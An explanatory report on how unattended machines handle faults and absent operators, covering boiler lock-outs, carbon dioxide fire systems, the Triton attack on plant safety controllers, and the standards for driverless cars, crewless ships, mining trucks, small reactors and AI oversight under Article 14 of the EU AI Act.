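According to CLAP, the European rules do not allow a boiler to restart by itself, even once, after an anomaly has shut it down. iTeh Standards' text of EN 12953-6 requires an operator to check the boiler in person after a lock-out and stay with it until it is running normally, even if someone starts it from a remote desk.

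British guidance lets people shut a boiler down remotely but not reset it after a lock-out. The 2019 edition, reprinted in PAPERmaking! (2019), requires the owner to provide a remote shutdown and lock-out if a competent operator cannot reach the boiler within a reasonable time. Treating the two differently is sensible because a mistaken remote shutdown loses some steam, while a mistaken remote restart could fire a boiler with a split pipe that nobody has seen.

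A power cut can defeat a lock-out if it wipes the controller's memory of the trip. When the supply returns, the controller may run the boiler as if it had never had a fault. The lock-out therefore has to survive a loss of power, for instance by using a mechanical latch. CLAP separately requires a manual reset when a heating system has locked out because its supply failed.

A reset that must be done on site does not suit a machine that is in danger when it stops, such as a crewless ship in a channel. Its designers might allow a remote reset for selected faults, provided the remote operator has enough readings to confirm that the cause has gone.

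### Rooms that somebody thought were empty

A fire-extinguishing system that floods a room with carbon dioxide can kill anyone inside. The gas smothers a fire by displacing oxygen, and designers normally aim for a concentration of at least 34 per cent. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000) warns that breathing concentrations above 17 per cent can cause unconsciousness and death within a minute.

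The agency found records of 62 accidents with these systems, which killed 119 people and injured 152. Of the deaths, 72 had occurred since 1975. Many of the accidents happened while people were maintaining the system or working near it. The true total may well be higher, since the agency may not have found records of every accident.

The usual safeguard begins with a switch that people keep at "manual" while they are in the room, so that the detectors sound an alarm but only a person can release the gas. The last person to leave turns it to "automatic". The switch shows only how somebody last set it, like the attendance switch in a ship's control room.

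If a worker comes back for a forgotten tool and leaves the switch at "automatic", the remaining protection is an alarm and a delay before the system acts. The delay has to be long enough for the slowest person to get out. Someone who takes 10 seconds to react and 25 to reach the door needs at least 35 seconds, and someone on a ladder may need more. But a longer delay also gives the fire more time to grow.

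Some systems have a hold-off button, which pauses the countdown while someone holds it down. The button helps if a colleague is still inside, but the person pressing it may have to stay close to the fire.

None of these measures helps if the gas discharges without warning. On 28 July 1998, a carbon dioxide system discharged into a building at a US government laboratory in Idaho while workers were switching off electrical breakers for maintenance. No alarm sounded first, and one worker died. Investigators from the US Department of Energy found that staff had disabled the system through its electronic controls but had not physically blocked the gas. A closed and locked valve would have stopped the gas regardless of the electronics.

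The opposite mistake is to leave the switch at "manual" when the room is empty. The detectors may then ring a bell that nobody hears while the fire spreads. A contact on the door can make the first mistake less likely by switching the system to "manual" whenever the door opens, but somebody still has to search the room and switch it back.

The de-energise-to-trip rule for boilers does not suit gas extinguishing systems, because a power cut would release the gas and could kill people when there was no fire. But if the system needs power to release the gas, a fire that burns through the power cable also disables the extinguisher. It is usually better to keep the gas in during a power cut and give the system its own battery.

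Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing an extinguishing agent that is less dangerous to people, such as water mist or a gas that people can breathe safely for a few minutes. These agents may cost more or suit fewer kinds of fire, but they are much less likely to kill someone if the system wrongly detects that the room is empty.

### Interference and separation

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malicious software that security researchers named Triton after the plant's Triconex controllers. The attackers had gained access to a computer that engineers used to program the controllers, and were apparently trying to insert their own instructions. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, and the investigation that followed exposed the attack.

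Nobody was hurt in the attack, but an attacker who controls the safety system could stop it from tripping in an emergency or make it trip when nothing is wrong. According to Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, staff had left a physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. Turning the key back and removing it is an easy safeguard, though engineers then have to visit the controller whenever they need to reprogram it.

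Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, describe a less direct danger, in which the response to a fault makes the plant easier to attack. After a trip, staff may connect diagnostic equipment or put a controller into maintenance mode, leaving the plant's computers in a state that its security team may never have assessed.

The researchers modelled attacks, faults and safety responses together on a simulated chemical plant. The attacker had a route to a critical failure only when the model included the safety responses, and the researchers reproduced each step of that route on a test network. They assumed that the attacker was already inside the company's ordinary computer network. A simulation also cannot show how common such routes are in working plants.

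Unattended sites may be more exposed to this problem because their staff are more likely to diagnose faults over a remote connection. The temporary connection needs its own timer, which should close the connection when it expires.

Separating the protective system from normal control limits what an attacker can reach and also protects against ordinary faults. The control system often causes the danger, for example when a feed-water controller sticks. If the protective system uses the same sensor, processor or valve, one fault may both create the danger and disable the response. The rule iTeh Standards gives for boilers is that limiters must work independently of each other and of the controls, unless those other functions cannot affect the limiters' safety function.

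A protective system that detects faults separately also needs a separate way to act on them. The automatic train protection on BHP's train monitored its speed and was meant to stop it if it rolled more than half a metre while parked. The ATSB found that the system detected the movement and requested braking, then did so again when the train passed a red signal and when it went too fast.

Every request went to the electronic brake system, which was already braking the few cars it could still reach. The train protection could not open a valve to empty the air pipe, although doing so might have applied the conventional brakes on the whole train. BHP has since developed software that gives the train protection access to all the train's braking modes, according to a safety notice from the ATSB (2022).

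Separation means more equipment to buy, test and repair. It can also keep a remote operator from seeing the safety system's readings, so they may not understand why it tripped. A one-way link solves most of the second problem by letting readings out of the safety system without letting commands in.

### The person who comes back

An engineer who arrives an hour after a trip may misjudge what happened from the machine's current state. Suppose a boiler's feed pump stops at 3:00, the limiter puts out the burner at 3:09, and the pump restarts by itself at 3:15. By 4:00 the water level is normal, but the burner is off and the factory has no steam. The obvious step is to relight the burner. The engineer would know to check the pump first only from a record of the earlier readings.

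The first alarm is usually the most useful item in that record, because one trip can set off many others, as it did on the Viking Sky. EN 12953-6 requires the boiler to show which limiter acted. CLAP also requires a display of the origin of any anomaly, and instructions for restarting the boiler after every kind of stop.

Under the British guidance in PAPERmaking!, the display should suit the people who will read it, so detailed readings that suit engineers in an office are unlikely to suit gatehouse staff.

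The people who came to the train at Nantes lacked the right expertise. The railway could not reach anyone who knew locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller, who was a qualified locomotive engineer and had secured trains there himself. The foreman and firefighters then left with every engine off. Apparently nobody in that conversation acted on the fact that the brakes needed air from an engine. A loud alarm for falling brake pressure might have alerted them to the connection.

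Controls can also give a false impression of what a machine is doing. When BHP's driver left the cab, the brake handle was still set to 39 per cent braking, although the system was commanding an emergency stop. Designers therefore have to decide which setting will apply when a person clears an emergency, and show it beforehand.

Arriving staff may be in danger themselves. The ATSB found that the gang sent to help BHP's driver approached the train without confirming that the driver had made it safe to work on. People who enter an unattended boiler house or engine room face a similar risk if the equipment can start without warning.

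A staged return of control can deal with most of these problems:

1. The machine stays in its safe state while the operator reads the record.
2. The operator locks the machine against unexpected movement or restart before inspecting it.
3. After finding and repairing the cause, the operator takes local control, so that nobody at a remote desk can act at the same time.
4. The operator restarts the machine at low output and stays until it runs normally.
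5. The operator restores any protection that somebody bypassed during the repair, and only then switches the machine back to unattended operation.

Designers can make equipment block unattended operation while safety devices are disabled. CLAP allows for boilers that can run with some safety devices disabled during certain operations, but disabling them must also switch off the boiler's unattended mode. A technician who forgets to remove a maintenance bypass then cannot leave the boiler running in that mode.

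The sequence suits machines that can safely wait. A pilot who regains consciousness near the ground, or an officer whose ship has lost its engine in a channel, may need control at once. The display has to show them within a few seconds what the automation is doing and what will change when they take over.

Records can also reveal mistakes before they cause an accident. The ATSB reports that BHP now analyses its locomotives' data logs to check that drivers have completed critical steps. If the company had done this after March 2017, it might have found other drivers who left the cab with the air pipe full. The software only produces the reports, so people must still read them and act on what they find.

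Most of these faults give some sign of themselves before they hurt anyone, and every safeguard has a cost that the owner should expect.

| Fault | Early sign | Safeguard | The safeguard's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timer ends the protection | Staff cannot say what the machine will do when the timer runs out | Hold until another safeguard takes over, or end in the safe state | Flat batteries, and shutdowns after forgotten tests |
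| The protection needs power or air | Nothing happens when a tester cuts the supply | Go to the safe state on losing the supply, with a mechanical backup | More false trips, and extra work to fit the backup |
| The machine restarts into the same fault | Several trips in one night, with normal readings in between | Lock-out with a reset on site | No output until somebody arrives |
| Gas floods an occupied room | People are working inside with the switch at "automatic" | A locked gas valve during maintenance, and an alarm and delay at other times | The fire has longer to grow, and somebody may forget to reopen the valve |
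| A maintenance bypass stays on | The unattended mode still works during a bypass | A bypass switches off the unattended mode | Somebody has to stay during the work |
| An attacker reaches the safety system | Unexplained trips, or a controller left open to reprogramming | Separate networks, a key switch and connections that close themselves | Slower repairs and more site visits |
| The protection acts through the system that failed | Both depend on the same valve or brake | A separate means of acting | More equipment to buy and test |
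| A returning operator misreads the machine | People reset it before they have read the record | A timed record, a display of the first alarm and a staged return | A slower restart |

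## Standards for driverless vehicles, crewless ships and autonomous machines

A lock-out or a second brake costs money, and some owners will fit one only if a law, a regulator or a customer insists. For boilers and ships' engine rooms, such rules are decades old and fairly specific. The rules for machines that drive, sail or dig with nobody aboard are mostly newer, and regulators are still changing several of them. Four questions make them easier to compare:

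1. What must the machine do without help?
2. What happens if a remote person does not answer?
3. Who may override the machine?
4. What evidence must the maker or owner produce?

A regulation binds everyone it covers, but a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the IEC or the American body UL is voluntary until a law, licence or contract refers to it. ISO also publishes *technical specifications*, which require less agreement than full standards, and *technical reports*, which contain information but no requirements.

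### The UN rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving while switched on. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the text in June 2026, and UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in roughly a month. But it was still a draft in the treaty notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, so press reports of its adoption were slightly early. It will count as adopted, and take effect the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. That points to the end of January 2027, which fits the date a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

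A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. The World Forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells security software to carmakers. It does not bind carmakers until a country writes it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must tell the World Forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thought it almost certain that the United States would not adopt the text.

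Both texts distinguish features that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, from features that need nobody. According to AUTOCRYPT, if the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the UN's term for much the same thing as a minimal risk condition.

The driving requirements are qualitative. The draft that Sidley analysed set no numerical performance requirements. It said that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. According to UN News, the overall benchmark is that the system must match or exceed a competent human driver. Like IMCO's 1971 test for engine rooms, this benchmark gives no figure for the performance of the absent human.

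### When remote help does not come

The draft UN text contains little about remote staff who fail to answer. It refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only *remote termination*, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination disables a driving feature until somebody withdraws the order. Negotiators could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify that both terms describe the same situation, in which a car needs support with a decision but continues to do all the driving.

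In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed settling the definitions first. It then suggested possible new requirements for how a car performs when expected remote support does not come, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo's cars faced this situation in San Francisco when they waited for overloaded staff to reply at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Until the negotiators write such a requirement, each company must address the problem in its own safety case.

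Regulators may learn of such failures afterwards. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists an interruption of remote interaction among the communication problems a manufacturer might report.

Manufacturers may report fewer cars that stop in bad places. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, so a manufacturer need not report one as a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition. A robotaxi that stopped across the doors of a fire station would thus have reached that condition. SAE's point also applies to conflicts with other road users while the car is coming to a stop. In July, negotiators removed provisions on the chosen stopping place from one part of the draft guidance and postponed the case of a stopped car whose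 position contributes to a collision.

As a partial remedy, Canada has proposed that the regulation give examples of resting positions, such as in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot, and require the system to select one as well as try to reach it. Designers would then have to explain how the car makes this choice, which the Cruise car got wrong.

### Taking back the wheel

The draft regulation is also unclear about when a person may take over. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group warned that one paragraph could seem to require the car to begin a handover whenever its user asks. They proposed that a car that needs no fallback user should begin a handover only if it can tell that the person is available to drive. Without this check, a moving car could hand control to a passenger who has just woken up.

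Under their other proposals, the system would keep safe control until the handover is complete, gradually reducing its steering and braking as the person takes over. If the car began to respond unsafely, the system could increase its control again. If the person was still not properly engaged when time ran out, the system would normally take the car to a mitigated risk condition, but it could keep driving if the person had asked for the handover.

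The "available time" depends on the situation, whereas UN Regulation No. 157, the earlier rule for lane-keeping on motorways, ordinarily gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. A variable time is more sensible in principle, since a car approaching a closed lane may have thirty seconds or only five. But the car then has to estimate how long the person has, and a wrong estimate could leave them too little time.

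### A safety case instead of a test

Under the UN texts, a manufacturer demonstrates safety mainly through a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system and test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must record safety-related data and monitor its cars after sale. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters relied on these requirements more than on strict tests with pass marks.

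A fixed test covers only the situations it specifies, such as the two checks for false activation in the American braking standard. A safety case can cover any situation the company and the authority think of, but its quality depends on the competence of the people who check it, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same argument.

Because accidents are few, engineers who monitor safety look for measurements that give earlier warning. The European Commission presented research that tested such measurements on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly show which was riskier about 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

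That score is less impressive when crashes are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose an alert catches 80 per cent of crashes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of normal trips, and one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. Only about one in 2,500 flagged trips would then end in a crash. Such a measurement is better for noticing that a whole fleet is getting worse than for judging a single trip.

The negotiators plan to adopt a guidance document in March 2027 and to produce amendments by January 2029. Their subjects include remote assistance and "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan has raised concerns that investigators may be unable to work out why such a system made a particular decision.

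### China, the European Union and the United States

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a fallback user, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within the conditions they were built for. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, and it must be able to change lanes to do so.

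In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission (2026) added specifications for automated valet parking in March. The UN text leaves open whether a remote operator may drive the vehicle, but the 2022 regulation forbids it in its definition of a remote intervention operator, and the car's own system must keep driving throughout. DGITM (2024), a French transport directorate, quotes that definition in full.

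A lost link therefore cannot leave the car without a driver, though the car may still have to wait for advice. An American industry group took a similar position in its best-practice document, AVSC (2023), under which remote staff give guidance but do not directly control the vehicle. By contrast, BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* includes remote driving "under very limited conditions", for slow vehicles on fixed routes. A vehicle that relied on a remote driver would need a much better way of handling a lost link than one that received only advice.

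The United States has no federal regulation of this kind. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is due to take comments until 31 July 2027. The new version may include chapters on remote assistance, driverless deployment and what a car does after a crash.

### Voluntary standards for driverless cars

UL 4600, whose third edition came out in 2023, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products with no human driver to supervise them. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark for driving. A company builds a safety case, an independent assessor checks it, and the company tracks measurements that would show if one of its claims was wrong. If the case relies on remote staff, it has to address what happens when they are slow or the link is down, but the standard does not set how long a car may wait for them.

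ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. A company applying the standard has to find as many unknown hazardous situations as it can, then show that the risk from those remaining is acceptably low.

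Showing this by driving alone takes a very long time. Suppose that a company accepts one dangerous misjudgement per 10 million kilometres. If misjudgements occur at random at exactly that rate, the probability of driving *d* million kilometres without one is:

*P = e^(−d ÷ 10)*

This falls to 5 per cent at about 30 million kilometres. A hundred test cars each covering 300 kilometres a day would need 1,000 days to drive that far, and the company would probably have changed the software long before they finished. Companies therefore also need simulation and analysis, and the argument linking these to the road tests becomes part of the evidence.

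ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is a technical specification for designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It combines work on faults, hazards that arise without a fault, and security. A draft from ISO gives calculating collision rates as one example of how to validate a system. A company could use both ISO documents to support a safety case under Regulation No. 185, but neither authorizes anyone to put a car on the road.

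### Crewless ships

IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026 as Resolution MSC.595(111) (IMO, annexes to *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, possibly through a new chapter of SOLAS (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

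The code applies to cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, a remote or autonomous ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, and it must still comply with SOLAS. This extends the 1971 test from the engine room to the whole ship, which makes the test harder to pass.

An autonomous ship may have a crew. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft of the code, reports that the definition depends on whether the equipment can control the ship without human assistance. Drafts of the code also used an *operational envelope*, the conditions in which a function may run, and a *fallback state*, which the owner has to design and which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within that envelope.

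The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when he is not on board, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). This formally preserves his final authority, but a master ashore can use it only through a working communications link, and he no longer shares the danger with the ship.

The code is goal-based, so it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the method to the owner. This is reasonable for a technology with few ships in service. But an owner's plan might allow a remote operator three minutes to answer an alarm, and a ship at 10 knots travels half a nautical mile in that time. That delay would usually be harmless in open water, but it could be too long elsewhere. The Damgracht collided two minutes after its engine stopped.

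IMO's committee is due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan how to gather experience with the voluntary code. It would help if that group collected remote operators' actual response times and counted link failures before anyone drafts the mandatory version.

### Trains and mining trucks

Driverless metros are older than driverless cars, so their main standard is more settled. IEC 62267, published in 2009, sets safety requirements for urban trains that run on separate tracks without a driver or without any staff aboard. It is voluntary, but a transport authority can make it a condition of a contract or licence.

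The standard covers the jobs that somebody on the train would otherwise do. Equipment or staff elsewhere must keep people and objects off the track, supervise the doors and platform edge, and handle emergencies. This is much easier on a separate track than on a street. Platform screen doors, for instance, remove most of the need to recognise a person on the rails.

Even so, stopping is not always the best response. A passenger who pulls an emergency handle in a tunnel may be reporting a fire, and a train that stops there leaves everyone a long walk from help. Many metros therefore let the train continue to the next station. Staff in a control centre can speak to the passengers and direct the train, but under the standard, each railway decides through its hazard analysis how quickly they must do so.

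ISO 17757, whose second edition dates from 2019, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Like IEC 62267, it relies heavily on keeping people away from the machines. A mine marks out an area where the machines run by themselves, and it controls who may enter. People need a way to stop the machines remotely, and a machine that loses its communications should go to a safe state.

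For a haul truck, the safe state is usually a stop with the brakes on. This is simpler than for a ship, but a loaded truck may stop on a steep ramp, and the brakes then have to hold until somebody arrives. BHP's ore train shows what can happen when the brakes depend on a timer. The mine's risk assessment has to cover this, rather than the standard, because the steepness of the ramp and the distance to the mechanics depend on the site.

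### Machines that need an active supervisor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is stricter about remote supervision than any of the voluntary standards. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless farm tractor, must work in an enclosed, protected area, be able to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles that it might endanger, or do both.

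Where relevant, the machine must also have a *supervisory function* that lets a remote supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may take these actions only when they can see the area, directly or through equipment, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

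A tractor that loses its link to the supervisor must stop, a rule that suits a tractor better than it would suit a ship. The regulation is less clear about what happens if the link works but the supervisor is away. It defines the supervision as remote and non-permanent, so nobody has to watch the screen continuously. An alert could therefore go unread, and the regulation sets no time after which the tractor must treat this as a failure.

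The supervisor can stop the machine but cannot use the supervisory function to drive it past a tripped protective device, and this limit is a strength. British boiler guidance is stricter about remote restarts, but they are easier to justify on a tractor with cameras than on a boiler.

The manufacturer's evidence includes a risk assessment and technical file. If a safety component uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour, an independent body must also assess it. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A year should be long enough to investigate most accidents but may be too short to reveal a fault that appears only every few winters.

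### Small reactors without a control-room crew

Part 50, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing framework, requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a reactor is running. A company would need an exemption to run a reactor remotely or without an operator. In a 2020 policy paper, SECY-20-0093, the commission's staff identified remote and autonomous operation as open questions for very small reactors.

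Part 53 is an alternative framework for new reactor designs, which Congress told the commission to complete by the end of 2027. The version the commission proposed in October 2024 would replace fixed crew numbers with staffing based on what the plant needs people to do. Plants whose safety analysis does not rely on any human action to deal with an accident could use operators with a simpler form of licence.

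The proposed category goes well beyond Britain's 30-minute rule, since a plant in it would have to protect itself without any help. If a remote operator did not answer, that would be a lesser problem, because the reactor's safety would not depend on the reply.

Under the proposal, a licensed operator would still monitor the plant and be able to shut it down. Letting the operator add protection in this way fits the nuclear rule on overrides, provided that nobody can use the same remote connection to switch protection off. An applicant would have to show that the plant can stay safe on its own and that its remaining staff can do the jobs assigned to them. The first is easier to show for a small reactor that cools naturally than for a large one that depends on pumps.

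### Software that learns

The usual safety standards assume that engineers can specify what software should do and test whether it does so. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes a full specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, discusses how to use such software where safety depends on it.

It sorts each application by what the software does and by how well engineers can apply existing safety standards to the technology. A network that decides when to shut down a machine needs far more scrutiny than one that only helps engineers during design or one that cannot affect safety. Existing standards are sufficient for the easiest class of technology. Engineers need extra methods for the middle class, and there are not yet sufficient methods for the hardest.

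Designers can usefully surround learned software with simpler protection. For example, a neural network might steer a warehouse vehicle while an ordinary laser scanner stops it if anything comes within a metre, without needing to recognise the object. This works well where stopping is safe, but a simple device may not be able to choose between braking and swerving, or find an airport where an aircraft can land.

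TR 5469 is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements, and it does not specifically address absent operators. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025, with three parts containing requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it would give assessors requirements to check a product against.

### Can a trip that acts alone satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This seems at first to rule out a system that acts with nobody present, but no court will have settled the question before the duty applies. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws.

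Many automatic trips fall outside the Act. A float switch that cuts off a burner is not AI, and neither is a controller that only follows rules an engineer wrote. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment come under their own EU laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. But the Act's listed uses include AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

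Suppose a gas company trains software to recognise a burst pipe from pressure readings and lets it close a valve at an unstaffed station. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the software effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

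There are good reasons to reject a strict reading of Article 14, under which the company broke the law because nobody could have decided against closing the valve at the moment it closed. The Article requires human confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The general paragraphs describe powers to intervene, and none of them makes a person's consent a condition of every action. This counts against the view that the special rule only raises the number of people who must confirm from one to two.

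The Article's wording on stopping also favours the gas company. The system's safe state is a closed valve, so a stop button could both shut the valve and switch off the software. The Article does not require the button to restore the flow of gas. An engineer can reverse the output later by inspecting the pipe and reopening the valve.

Besides installing the software, the company would still have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Someone would need to learn promptly that the valve had closed, understand why and be able to intervene. It would be hard to call the oversight effective if the closure left a hospital without heating and the on-call engineer's phone was off.

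Irreversible actions are harder to oversee. Nobody can undo a release of carbon dioxide once it has filled a room, so people have to exercise most of their oversight beforehand, by deciding when the automatic mode may be on, testing it and providing a hold-off button. The Act allows for this to some extent, because it requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. But the less anyone can do afterwards, the stronger the evidence has to be that the software will recognise the danger correctly.

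A safety function that acts alone can therefore probably satisfy Article 14 if its designers treat oversight as something people do before, during and after it acts. The worst way to comply would be to make a person approve each activation without time to think, which would weaken the protection and give the company somebody to blame.

### Who sets the time limit?

| Text and status in late 2026 | What the machine must do alone | If a remote person does not answer | Who may override | Main evidence |
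|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185: approved, expected in force January 2027 | Drive, and reach a mitigated risk condition | No specific rule yet | The user, through a handover; remote staff can disable a feature | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring |
| UL 4600: voluntary, 2023 | Whatever the safety case claims | The safety case must cover it | Depends on the design | Safety case with independent assessment |
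| ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/TS 5083 (2025): voluntary | Keep risk acceptable in the conditions it was built for | Part of the company's analysis | Depends on the design | Analysis, simulation and road tests |
| IMO code for autonomous ships: voluntary since July 2026 | Stay as safe as a conventional ship | A fallback state that the owner designs | The master, aboard or ashore | Proof that the ship meets the code's goals |
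| IEC 62267: voluntary, 2009 | Replace the driver's and attendants' safety tasks | Depends on the railway's hazard analysis | Control-centre staff | Hazard analysis |
| ISO 17757: voluntary, 2019 | Work within a controlled area | Safe state if communications fail | People with a remote stop | Risk assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation: applies from 20 January 2027 | Avoid people and obstacles, or stay in a protected area | No operation if the supervisory function is inactive | A supervisor with limited commands | Technical file, with outside assessment of some learning components |
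| NRC Part 53, as proposed in 2024 | In one category, handle accidents with no human action | Safety should not depend on the answer | A licensed operator can shut down | Safety analysis and a staffing plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 14: from December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific action | No specific rule | Assigned overseers, as far as proportionate | Documentation of the oversight measures |

None of the texts in the table sets a general time within which a remote person must answer. The rules that do set a time cover narrower cases. Regulation No. 157 gives a driver in the seat ten seconds, and the American rule for towing vessels gives the person steering ten minutes between resets. ONR's 30 minutes apply to reactors with a crew. In each case the regulator knew roughly what kind of machine it was regulating and where the person would be.

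A single limit on staff response time would be wrong for most driverless vehicles and crewless ships, because ten seconds is a long time for a car in a junction but hardly any time for a ship's operator to work out what an alarm means. This is a good reason to leave the figure to the safety case. However, a company might then leave it out or give only an average. A claim that staff usually answer within ten seconds could be true on every ordinary day but useless in a power cut.

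Regulators could close much of this gap without setting the time limits themselves. They could require each company to state how long its machine can safely wait in each kind of situation, and what the machine does when that time runs out. The company would also have to show how many requests its staff can answer at once, then report how often replies came too late in actual use.

The same approach would help with fleets. Most of these texts cover a single machine or type of machine, not what happens when a whole fleet stops at once. Few companies publish their full safety cases, so a fire department that has to get past the stopped cars usually cannot check the company's assumptions.
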